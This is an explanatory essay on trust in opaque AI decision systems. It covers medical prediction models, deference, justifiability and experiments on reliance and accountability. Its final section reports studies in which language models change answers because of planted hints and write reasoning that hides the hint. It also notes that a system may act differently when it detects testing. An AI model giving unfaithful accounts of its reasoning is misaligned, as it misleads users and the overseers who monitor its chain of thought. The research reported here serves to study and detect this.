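Deciding which patients count as "like this one" is also hard. Researchers can match a woman's age, her breast density and her clinic's make of X-ray machine, but the more details they match, the fewer cases remain, even though those cases are more relevant. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and no formula solves it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, warn that people and AI working together can have excellent overall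 results while their error rates differ sharply between groups. They treat past success as only one of several signs of reliability.

### When the right answer never arrives

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán also point out that nobody has the right answer when a decision is made, since anyone who had it would not need the AI. (Mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check a finished proof.) Sometimes nobody ever learns the right answer. Véliz and colleagues describe patients who recover from surgery for a tumour that would never have harmed them, so their cases look like successes. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment, and that the evidence on Durán and Jongsma's list cannot. Durán and Jongsma could add such trials to their open-ended list, but a hospital that counts only correct diagnoses would still miss the problem.

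In their example, patients are overtreated because the world has changed since the system was tested. The system learns that people in one postal district have a higher risk of severe cancer because of a toxic factory there. If the factory closes, the system may go on overestimating the severity of cancers in that district, and some patients will have surgery they don't need. Collecting more cases from before the closure would not help. A system that can detect when it is being tested creates a similar problem, because it may behave differently in ordinary use.

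Updating the model is the obvious remedy, but the new version lacks the old one's record. Véliz and colleagues see this as a weakness in the comparison with aspirin, which works the same way every year. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe what happens to users when a new version gives a different answer to the same input and they can't tell why. Doctors learn over time when to rely on a system and when to be careful, and an update can make that knowledge outdated without their noticing. If the old and new versions are each wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases, but not the same 100, accuracy is unchanged, but doctors who learned to double-check the cases the old version got wrong are now checking the wrong patients.

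The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", but many smaller changes fall below that threshold. The US Food and Drug Administration relies mainly on a plan in which manufacturers set out in advance which changes they expect to make and how they will control them. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that companies should tell users about changes large enough to affect how they rely on the system, since announcing every change would overwhelm them. Before releasing a new version, a company can also test it on stored cases with known answers, which quickly gives it a record, though only on old cases.

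### The asthma error

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so a hospital could prioritize those at greatest risk. According to *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), it had learned from the records of 14,199 patients. The model was transparent. It added up a separate contribution from each fact about a patient, and from some pairs of facts, so people could see how each one affected the prediction, including that having asthma *lowered* a patient's predicted risk.

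Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous. When the researchers checked the data, they concluded that patients with asthma had probably done better because they received prompt, aggressive treatment, as *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) recounts. If the hospital had used the model without examining how it made its predictions, it would have given patients with asthma low priority for that treatment.

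The track record would not have revealed the problem. Suppose, for example, that 5 in 100 pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 20 in 100 would die without it. If all the patients in the records got intensive care, a model that gives them a 5% risk will test as accurate, no matter how many more cases from the same hospitals are added. But the 5% figure holds only while these patients keep getting that care. If the hospital sends them home because their predicted risk is low, 15 more in every 100 will die.

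*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a similar model that treated asthma as protective but still scored 0.853 on cases set aside for testing, where guessing would score 0.5. The researchers corrected it by removing asthma's effect on the prediction. They call this change conservative, since asthma should arguably raise the risk. The correction might well lower the model's score on the old cases, because patients with asthma did die less often in them. A hospital that chose between the two versions by score could therefore pick the more dangerous one.

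According to London, the same pattern in a more accurate neural network led Caruana and colleagues to prefer transparent models. London himself argues that the network correctly predicted who dies under the usual treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs treatment. He concludes that hospitals should test a system on the decision they want it to support. This is good advice, and a trial in which doctors followed the network would have exposed the error. But some patients with asthma might have died in the trial, while inspecting the transparent model put nobody at risk.

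Inspection worked here because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. They were less sure about another pattern, in which patients over 100 seemed to have a lower risk than slightly younger ones. *Interpretability, Then What?* says that finding out whether that was true would take further causal research. Inspection is also unlikely to catch a false pattern that looks sensible, as the theory behind radical mastectomy did.

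Even an accurate model with a faithful explanation can give people false beliefs about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical models that both predict perfectly, though only one matches the real structure of what it predicts. A scientist who believes a faithful explanation of the matching model is right only by luck, because she would have had equally good evidence for the other one. In a real example, the pneumonia model predicted well, and "asthma lowers the risk" faithfully described how it did so, but asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia.

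### When to overrule a better judge

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange examines the argument that users should accept whatever a system says if it has a better record than they do. Suppose a system gets 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a doctor gets 80% right, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 230 times, and the system will be right in 190 of these. If the doctor always defers, she gets 950 cases right. If she sides with the system in a random half of the disagreements, she gets only 875 right.

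Lange nevertheless rejects complete deference. Users may wrongly assume that a very accurate system has already considered everything they know, and a doctor who gives up her own reasons for a bare output gets no new reasons in return. He thinks users should treat the output as strong evidence to combine with their own. They should normally defer, but hold back in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which people have tested the system.
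- There are signs of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system has plausibly not considered.

The last condition can improve on complete deference. Suppose the doctor overrules the system in only 30 of the 230 disagreements, when she has information that wasn't available to it, such as the fact that the factory has closed. Her total rises from 950 to 960 if she is right in 20 of these, but falls to 940 if she is right in only 10. Overruling the system therefore helps only if she is right more than half the time she does it, and being a good doctor in general does not guarantee this.

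Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that researchers can test a system's reliability and fairness without understanding it. They argue that doctors still benefit from seeing its reasons, because they can then catch a rare mistake or notice something they had overlooked. In their example, a transparent system recommends a different treatment from the doctor's, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, learns that this ethnicity is associated with a genetic disposition to a disease she had not considered, and changes her mind. With an opaque system, she could have accepted the better treatment but would have learned nothing she could apply to later patients.

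### Reasons for a decision nobody can explain

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives explanation a smaller role than *Critical Engagement*, which Savulescu also co-wrote. It claims that people can trust a model they do not understand as long as it is reliable and justifiable. The two papers are compatible, since *Critical Engagement* says only that transparency is valuable, not that it is necessary.

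Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he thinks he has a blood-borne disease and knows the donation service will test for it. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, because he puts others at risk when he could have asked his doctor for a test.

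Babic and colleagues think that programs such as LIME are meant to give motivating reasons but cannot. LIME's simple approximation holds only near a single case, so the factors it reports for one loan applicant may be wrong for the next. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximations can help doctors understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. Babic and colleagues would prefer people to look directly for normative reasons.

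They compare this to an American appeal court. The appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors. She does not try to find out what actually moved the trial judge, who may have had an unconscious preference for the prosecution. Similarly, if an opaque system puts a patient low in the queue for a kidney, the people responsible should compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected survival with those of other patients, and make sure that race and religion play no part. They would struggle to justify a queue in which 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health all came before 50 healthy black patients in their twenties.

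Such a review can justify Tom's place without revealing its cause if the standard is clear enough. If the rule is that the sickest patients come first, and everyone ahead of Tom is sicker than he is, his place is right however the system chose it. But in that case the hospital could have applied the rule itself. Babic and colleagues answer that people may agree on which factors matter without knowing how much weight each should have. If so, a reviewer can reject an obviously bad queue but can't say whether Tom belongs in 57th place or 40th. A track record can't settle this either, because no later event will show which place was correct.

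A diagnosis is different because it can turn out to be right or wrong. A hospital can justify recalling a woman for tests by saying that a system with an excellent record gave her scan a high score. That is a good reason, but every woman with that score would get the same one. It justifies the hospital's policy of following the system without identifying anything specific in her scan. This may be enough for a patient who wants the most accurate reading available, but it would not have satisfied Eric Loomis, who wanted a chance to show that his score was wrong.

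Reviewing decisions one at a time can also miss a bad reason when a good one is available. Babic and colleagues make an exception to their appeal court comparison for a judge who took a bribe, but someone has to discover the bribe first. They also imagine an organ allocation system that is fair and transparent except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Their point is that understanding a system need not lead to trust, since anyone who understood this one would trust it less. But that person would have found a real fault, which a review of individual decisions could easily miss. For example, a driver with a poor prognosis would be given a sound medical reason for a low place in the queue.

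Researchers could eventually detect the rule about red sports cars from statistics. Suppose 45% of patients who drive red sports cars get a kidney within a year, compared with 50% of other patients. Researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anyone who could read the algorithm would find the rule in minutes.

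## What experiments show about people's trust (2015–2026)

A good record can justify relying on an opaque system, but people may still refuse to rely on it, or may rely on it for a worse reason. To find out what affects people's reliance and trust, researchers change one feature of a system or its setting and see how people respond. Nearly all of these experiments measure reliance or self-reported trust, since participants in a short online study have little chance to feel betrayed.

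### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the accuracy of a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. The model was equally opaque whether or not participants had watched it, so opacity can't explain the difference. Those who had watched it were reacting to its record, but they seem to have judged its mistakes more harshly than a person's larger ones.

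Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency. Their participants made estimates from a picture and forecast the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. They gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Researchers who tried to predict this result got it wrong. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among experienced forecasters, who used less of the algorithm's advice than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

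The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveys experiments mostly from 2020 onwards and concludes that people have no general tendency to distrust algorithms or to defer to them. Opacity can put people off a useful system, as can a wish to stay in control or distrust of the institution using it. Irlenbusch also warns against treating every refusal as a mistake, since some people object on principle to a machine making certain decisions, however accurate it is.

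### Feeling that one understands

The double-standard argument assumes that human decisions are opaque too, but people may not experience them that way. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, ran three experiments with about 400 people each. Participants rated how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm does a job, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to expose gaps in what people think they know. The table gives the average ratings.

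| Job | Person | Algorithm | Person, after trying to explain | Algorithm, after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video interviews for a job | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

At first, people rated their understanding of the radiologist about 1.5 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Among those who had tried to explain the job, the gap was only 0.3 points. The gap was larger in the hiring experiment, where people who had tried to explain still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher. The ratings measure only how confident people were, because nobody tested what they knew.

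Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would do a job themselves and assume that another person does it similarly. They tested this by asking some participants to write about what made them different from a radiologist or an algorithm before rating their understanding. Trying to explain the radiologist's work lowered people's ratings by 1.06 points without this exercise but only 0.36 points with it, because people who had done it were less confident to begin with. The exercise made no significant difference for the algorithm.

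Another experiment, on hiring, linked this mistaken sense of understanding to greater trust in human decisions. So opacity may affect trust mainly when people notice it. A hospital could in principle get patients to trust its radiologist and its AI system equally by reminding them how little they know about the radiologist's methods. The patients' beliefs would then be more accurate, but the radiologist and the AI system would be as opaque as before.

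### Explanations against results

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compares the two remedies most directly. It reports an experiment with 800 people recruited on one online platform and 711 on another. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including their ages and how they had rated each other, and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI model's estimate for the same couple and could change their own. More accurate answers earned a bonus of up to $5.

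Some participants saw a bar chart showing which facts most influenced the model, either in general or for that particular couple, while others saw no explanation. Half of the participants also learned after each answer whether the couple had gone on a second date, so they could see over time how often the model was right.

To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how far people moved towards the AI's estimate:

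weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 30%, sees the AI estimate 70% and settles on 50% gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the AI's estimate gives it a weight of 0, and adopting it gives it a weight of 1.

Learning the outcomes increased this weight by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The explanations increased it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of these four effects was statistically significant. Combining explanations with outcomes had no detectable effect beyond their separate effects. Outcomes had a larger effect than explanations in both experiments, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the exact size of the difference is unclear.

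This favours the accountability explanation, or at least the part about track records, but the experiment has important limits. The explanations were post hoc and the model remained opaque, so the result does not show how people would respond to a model whose workings they could follow. The stakes were low, and everyone saw the same ten couples, which is a very short record. The model was right about 79% of the time on new couples. A model that accurate will get six or fewer right in about one in seven sets of ten, and participants who saw such a set might have been less impressed.

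People's estimates did not improve nearly as much as their reliance on the model increased. Learning the outcomes reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the second. Part of the reason is that people overreacted in both directions. The share of answers that went beyond the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People often moved away after following the AI on one couple and finding that their own first estimate had been better. Dietvorst and his colleagues saw a similar reaction, although here feedback raised reliance overall.

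On average, people's scores improved as they moved toward the AI's estimate and past it, until they had moved about twice as far as it suggested. The scoring may partly explain this. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, someone who says 70% will be off by 42 percentage points on average, while someone who says 100% will be off by only 30. The researchers' main measure therefore rewarded overconfident answers, as long as they leaned toward the likelier outcome.

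### What people say they want

People say they want explanations. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In the first, participants read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI's decisions could be explained in non-technical terms, even if those decisions were accurate. The typical rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only made a recommendation to a person.

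People considered explanations more important when a decision had serious consequences or when resources were scarce. In one study, 84 people read different versions of the same five cases, such as an AI that decides who gets a vaccine. Higher stakes raised their ratings of an explanation's importance by 0.85 points on a five-point scale, and scarcity raised them by 0.49. Better accuracy reduced the demand for explanations only slightly. Even for a system that was right 90% of the time, people on average rated an explanation as more than moderately important.

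The researchers then had participants choose between accuracy and explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants placed it on the accuracy side, and slightly closer to full accuracy when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. So they were most willing to give up explanations in the cases where other participants had most wanted them. In the largest study, which had 1,344 participants, the overall preference for accuracy was clear, but the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny.

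The choice was rather lopsided, because an AI that is never accurate is useless however well anyone can explain it. A patient is more likely to choose between, say, a system that finds 90 of every 100 tumours and one that finds 85 but is easier to explain, and the slider does not show which people would prefer. Nussberger and colleagues also point out that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more attractive. Participants could also take the stated accuracy for granted. Real patients have to decide whether to believe a claim that a system is accurate, and their decision may depend on who makes the claim and what that person stands to lose.

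Citizens' juries, in which members of the public discuss a question before giving their views, have produced a similar result. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making*, jurors valued explanations less in healthcare than in other fields when weighing them against accuracy. Those who favoured accuracy mentioned the effects of decisions on people and the efficiency of services. Those who favoured explanations said these would help people improve their future prospects and find and correct bias. Such reasons concern what people can do with an explanation, and they apply better to a rejected job applicant than to a woman waiting to hear whether she has cancer.

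People raise a wider range of concerns when asked for their own reasons. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries pairs of imaginary AI products and asked which they would trust more, and why. One pair matched a program that listens for signs of dementia in speech with one that examines photographs of skin. From almost 3,000 written answers, Inie identified four lines of reasoning, including "black box" and "human favoritism" rationales. One South African participant disliked a product's data collection but expected the product to be more accurate because it would use her own data.

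The survey shows that some people cite opacity as a reason, but not how many do, because Inie looked for kinds of reasoning and did not count them. People were also not choosing between AI and a human, since all the products used AI. People's stated reasons may differ from the real causes, as they did in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. Ahn's participants, for example, relied more on the AI after seeing outcomes, whatever they might have said about explanations.

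### Someone who has to answer

Experiments on responsibility are newer and have produced less consistent results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked 978 people in China to imagine that an AI system had calculated a welfare payment for them. Each participant read three versions of the story. The versions differed in who had to answer for the calculation (the AI system itself, its developers or the officials using it) and to whom (political leaders, experts or citizens).

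People trusted the arrangement more when humans had to answer for the calculation, but only by 0.03 standard deviations. They preferred the officials to the developers by 0.15. They also preferred accountability to citizens over accountability to political leaders, by 0.09, and over accountability to experts, by 0.13. The researchers suggest that experts may have rated low because of their ties to government in China, so this result might not hold elsewhere.

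These effects are much smaller than that of outcome feedback in the speed-dating study, but the two are not directly comparable. Every version of the welfare story had someone answering to someone else, so the experiment tested who should be accountable, not whether accountability increases trust. The researchers also excluded about a third of the 1,672 people who started, because they failed a check that asked who answered to whom. If so many people miss this detail in a short story, patients may well miss it in a hospital leaflet.

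Wang and colleagues think the effects were also smaller because nothing went wrong in the story. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026) supports this with three survey experiments in China, involving 1,135 people, that varied how accountable an AI system was and how well it worked. Accountability mattered most to whether people saw the system as legitimate when its decisions left citizens worse off, while how well it worked mattered more when citizens benefited. People may not think much about who is responsible until something goes wrong for them. Eric Loomis's case fits this pattern, since he challenged his risk score after it had counted against him.

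Accountability can also affect how people judge the humans who use AI. Some ethicists worry that judges will follow an algorithm to avoid blame, or will fear punishment if they reject its advice and are wrong. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this in two survey experiments with three representative US samples. They found no support for the patterns of blame they had expected, whether or not the judge agreed with the algorithm. Real judges might still fear such blame, and officials sometimes act as if an algorithm will protect them from it. Nussberger and colleagues mention a Covid-19 vaccination programme that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Those responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula written by hand.

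When an AI system corrects a human, people also seem to keep their attention on the human. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes a simulated academic advising session in which an AI assistant corrected a human adviser. The experiment found no effects on trust in the AI, and the researchers suggest that participants still held the adviser responsible. The researchers inferred this from trust ratings and did not ask about responsibility directly. Every correction the AI made was also right, so participants had no reason to blame it.

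Giving users some control may do more for reliance than telling them who is responsible. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A right of appeal might work similarly, since it lets people act on their doubts. But changing a forecast oneself is different from asking an official to change it, so these experiments don't show whether appeals increase trust.

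*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) describes an experiment now under way that should provide better evidence. Participants forecast product demand with the help of an AI tool. Some are responsible for the tool's errors, while for others an outside team monitors and corrects the tool and answers for its errors. Separately, some participants receive information about how the tool was developed, what data it learned from and how reliable it is. The experiment is due to run until December 2027 and has no results yet.

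Its results may be difficult to interpret. People who hear that a team is correcting the tool have good reason to expect better forecasts, so they might rely on it more because it seems more accurate rather than because someone else is responsible. They might also take less care because a mistake would not be their fault. The information about the tool also combines openness with a track record, so the experiment can't show which matters more. A second experiment will vary blame, monitoring and the right to challenge the tool separately, which should solve the first problem.

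### After a mistake

Several studies examine how AI systems can win people back after an error. In an online experiment with 261 people, described by TU Dortmund, a conversational AI agent failed and then tried to regain people's trust, either in a human-like way or by explaining what had happened. Both approaches restored stated trust about equally well, but more people kept using the agent after an explanation. This is better evidence for explanations than the speed-dating study offers, perhaps because people who have just seen a system fail have a specific question that an explanation can answer.

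*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It compared routine, empathic and explanatory chatbot apologies in a study of 162 people. They generally preferred the explanatory kind, though this depended on the type of error. Accepting blame also seems to help. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people thought AI agents that apologised sincerely and took the blame were more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. With so few participants, this result is only suggestive.

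None of these apologies made anyone accountable for the error. The agent lost nothing by accepting blame, and its apology did not commit anyone to correcting the fault or compensating the user. People may assume a commitment where there is none, as Peters warned about explanations. Companies could therefore win back users with a well-written apology without fixing the fault. A more useful experiment would compare an apology alone with an apology plus a refund, and test whether people returned only to systems whose makers had fixed the problem.

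### More trust or better-placed trust

Getting people to rely more on AI is an improvement only if they do it in the right cases. Irlenbusch argues that the aim should be calibrated reliance, meaning that people follow a system when it improves their decisions and hold back when it is unreliable, biased or not accountable enough. Counting how often people follow advice can't show whether they followed it in the right cases.

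Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The table compares what might happen if people see no explanations, explanations that make every answer sound convincing, or explanations that help them spot mistakes.

| | Right answers accepted (out of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 8 | 64 | 68 |
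| Convincing explanations | 60 | 14 | 74 | 66 |
| Explanations that expose mistakes | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

Both kinds of explanation raise reliance by about the same amount, but people do slightly worse with the convincing ones than with no explanation, and much better with the others. Someone who accepted every answer would make 80 correct decisions, so people given explanations also need to do better than that.

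Some recent evidence suggests that explanations can work like those in the middle row. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to assess six job applicants using their CVs and an AI system's scores. Three applicants' scores were accurate, and the other three applicants' scores were 40% too low, so someone who deserved 80 points would get 48. Half the participants also saw explanations of the scores.

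People noticed that something was wrong with the low scores and moved further from them than from the accurate ones. But those who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who did not. For accurate scores, the explanations made little difference. The explanations seem to have made wrong scores more persuasive, although the researchers had hoped they would make errors easier to spot by drawing attention to places where the system had misread a CV. The researchers collected the data in 2022 from people interested in recruitment, and users with more experience of AI mistakes might be more suspicious now.

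Explanations may also affect how responsible people consider an AI system. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people estimate prices with advice from an AI system, and gave some of them explanations of the advice. They looked at how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. The explanations were directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But they also made people see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the result, and both perceptions were associated with more of them.

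Explaining an AI's judgments may reduce opacity but weaken accountability, because users may feel less responsible for checking them. In many workplaces, that checking is the main protection against the AI's errors. The evidence about responsibility is weaker than the evidence about the effects of explanations, because Matschak and colleagues decided at random who saw an explanation, but not who felt responsible. People who were already less careful might have been both quicker to hand responsibility to the AI and quicker to accept its mistakes.

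Track records have a similar problem. In the speed-dating study, reliance increased a lot but accuracy improved only a little. A good overall record gives people a reason to rely on a system more, but it doesn't show them which of its answers to doubt.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary explanation, track record and liability together for both human and AI decision-makers. Ahn and colleagues compared explanation and track record, but only for an AI model. The welfare experiments in China varied responsibility, and one also varied how well the system worked, but none had a person decide without AI. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that it is unclear whether knowing an adviser's accuracy rate affects people the same way when the adviser is an algorithm as when it is a human, particularly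 in settings with high accountability.

In *AI, Complexity, and Explanations*, a study registered in 2026, Andor et al. plan to test 9,000 people in the US, Spain and Germany. Another participant or an AI system will choose a lottery for them, and they will decide whether to overrule the choice. Some of the AI's choices will come with explanations, but none of the human choices will. The study can therefore show whether an explanation makes people more willing to accept an AI's choice, but not whether an explanation would have the same effect on their willingness to accept a person's choice.

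The full experiment could use the scan example. Participants would read that either a radiologist or an AI system had judged a mammogram to be normal. The 16 versions would also vary whether participants saw an explanation, whether they saw a good track record, and whether the hospital promised compensation for a missed cancer. If opacity is the main obstacle, the explanation should increase trust most, for the radiologist as well as the AI. If missing accountability is the obstacle, the record and the promise should matter more. If participants still preferred the radiologist when all three were equal, there would have to be another cause, such as familiarity or the mistaken feeling that they understand her.

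Researchers would need a large study, of about 1,400 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the size of the preference for officials over developers in the welfare study. They would need about 5,600 to detect a difference of that size between how much an explanation matters for AI and how much it matters for a radiologist. Dharanikota and Ilango plan to have about 80 people in each group, which is enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 when they combine groups, but probably not one of 0.15.

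The experiment would also need to include some wrong judgments that participants had a fair chance of noticing. Otherwise it would show what makes people follow advice, but not whether any of these measures helps them follow good advice and reject bad advice.

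## Language models that give reasons and make assertions (2022–2026)

A language model can explain a decision as fluently as it states one. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models solved more problems if the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps first. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and companies have since trained "reasoning models" to write a long one before they answer. A recruiter who asks such a model about an applicant can read paragraphs of reasons, which COMPAS never supplied. Those reasons remove much of the opacity if they are faithful, but they may leave out the real cause of the model's judgment, as shoppers' sensible answers did when researchers asked them about stockings.

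### Planting a hint

To test whether a stated reason is faithful, researchers need to know what really caused an answer, so they create a cause themselves:

1. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changed to C.
4. They check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint.

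Researchers usually measure faithfulness as the share of these cases in which the model mentions the hint. Suppose a model switches to C because of the professor's hint and then writes a chemistry argument for C. The reader can follow every sentence of the argument but still not know what produced the answer, so the judgment remains opaque.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. Claude mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out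 the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so greater detail did not indicate a more faithful explanation. When training led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, which is too small a difference to explain the 50-point spread between models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a similar test on medical questions with versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Hints that pointed to a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 65 to 74 points. Claude acknowledged the wrong hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did.

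Users may also see less than the model has written, because some products show only the final answer or a summary of the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted wrong answer, searching the chain of thought and the answer for words related to the hint. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases and in neither text in 11.8%. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained such words, although 93% of its chains of thought did. Searching for words like "professor" is crude, but paraphrasing is unlikely to explain a difference this large. This part of the opacity is more like secrecy than a result of the model's scale, because a company could remove it by showing people the chain of thought.

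An explanation that mentions no improper influence is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Suppose applicants' surnames sway a model in 100 of 1,000 hiring decisions, and the surname appears in its explanation in 25 of those. Of the 975 explanations that don't mention the surname, 75 leave out a real influence. Reading one of the 975 should lower a recruiter's estimate of the chance that the surname affected the decision only from 10% to 7.7%. If the surname appeared in the explanation in 90 of the 100 cases, the estimate would fall to 1.1%. The recruiter needs a track record for the model's explanations as well as its decisions.

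### When stated reasoning is informative

A model's stated reasoning is a better guide to how it reached its answer when it could not have reached that answer without the reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues reported this in 2025, and *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) extends the finding to eleven models. In the simple version of the experiment, the prompt contains a hinted answer that the model can copy. In the complex version, the model has to calculate the hinted answer, for example by working out a number that stands for a letter. Models tend to write out this calculation, so a reader can see that they used the hint.

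This is reassuring about complicated misconduct, such as a scheme to falsify accounts, which a model would probably have to plan in writing. It is less reassuring about prejudice, because a surname, like a simple hint, can sway a model without any calculation. Some of the written reasoning also has no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

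Training can make models more open about hints. *CRoS* (2026), named after a training method, describes a number puzzle in which a hint led seven differently trained models to change their answer from 1, which was correct, to 0. Most justified 0 without mentioning the hint. The model trained with CRoS and one other acknowledged the hint, so a reader could see why they gave the wrong answer.

A model's stated reason can be faithful and still be a very bad reason. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told three small models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. One model's chain of thought included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." That sentence may well accurately describe what led the model to its answer, making it a motivating reason in the sense Babic and colleagues use, but it does not justify the answer.

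The researchers measured each hint's effect as a change in the log-odds of the hinted answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives it. An increase of 1 raises a probability of 20% to about 40%, or 50% to about 73%. For a question with four options, they could also calculate how much a hint *should* matter. Suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It names option C with probability r if C is right and (1 − r)/3 if C is wrong, so its hint should change the log-odds by

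log(3r / (1 − r)).

This is zero when r is 25%, because the source is then no better than chance, and negative when r is lower. But two of the models moved substantially towards the hinted answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or 0%. The models tested have only two or three billion parameters, and much larger ones may weigh sources better.

### Checking reasons against the inside of the model

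Interpretability researchers can also compare a model's stated reason with what happens inside the model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a proper check tests whether suppressing the feature that the model names as the cause of its answer steers it away from that answer. It also tests whether the explanation stays the same when the request for it is reworded.

A language model's internal values can reveal what influences its answer at least as well as its chain of thought does. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple detectors on these values to predict whether a model would use a hint. The detectors did as well as a second language model that read the whole chain of thought when they were applied before the first model had written anything, and better when they were applied after the chain of thought.

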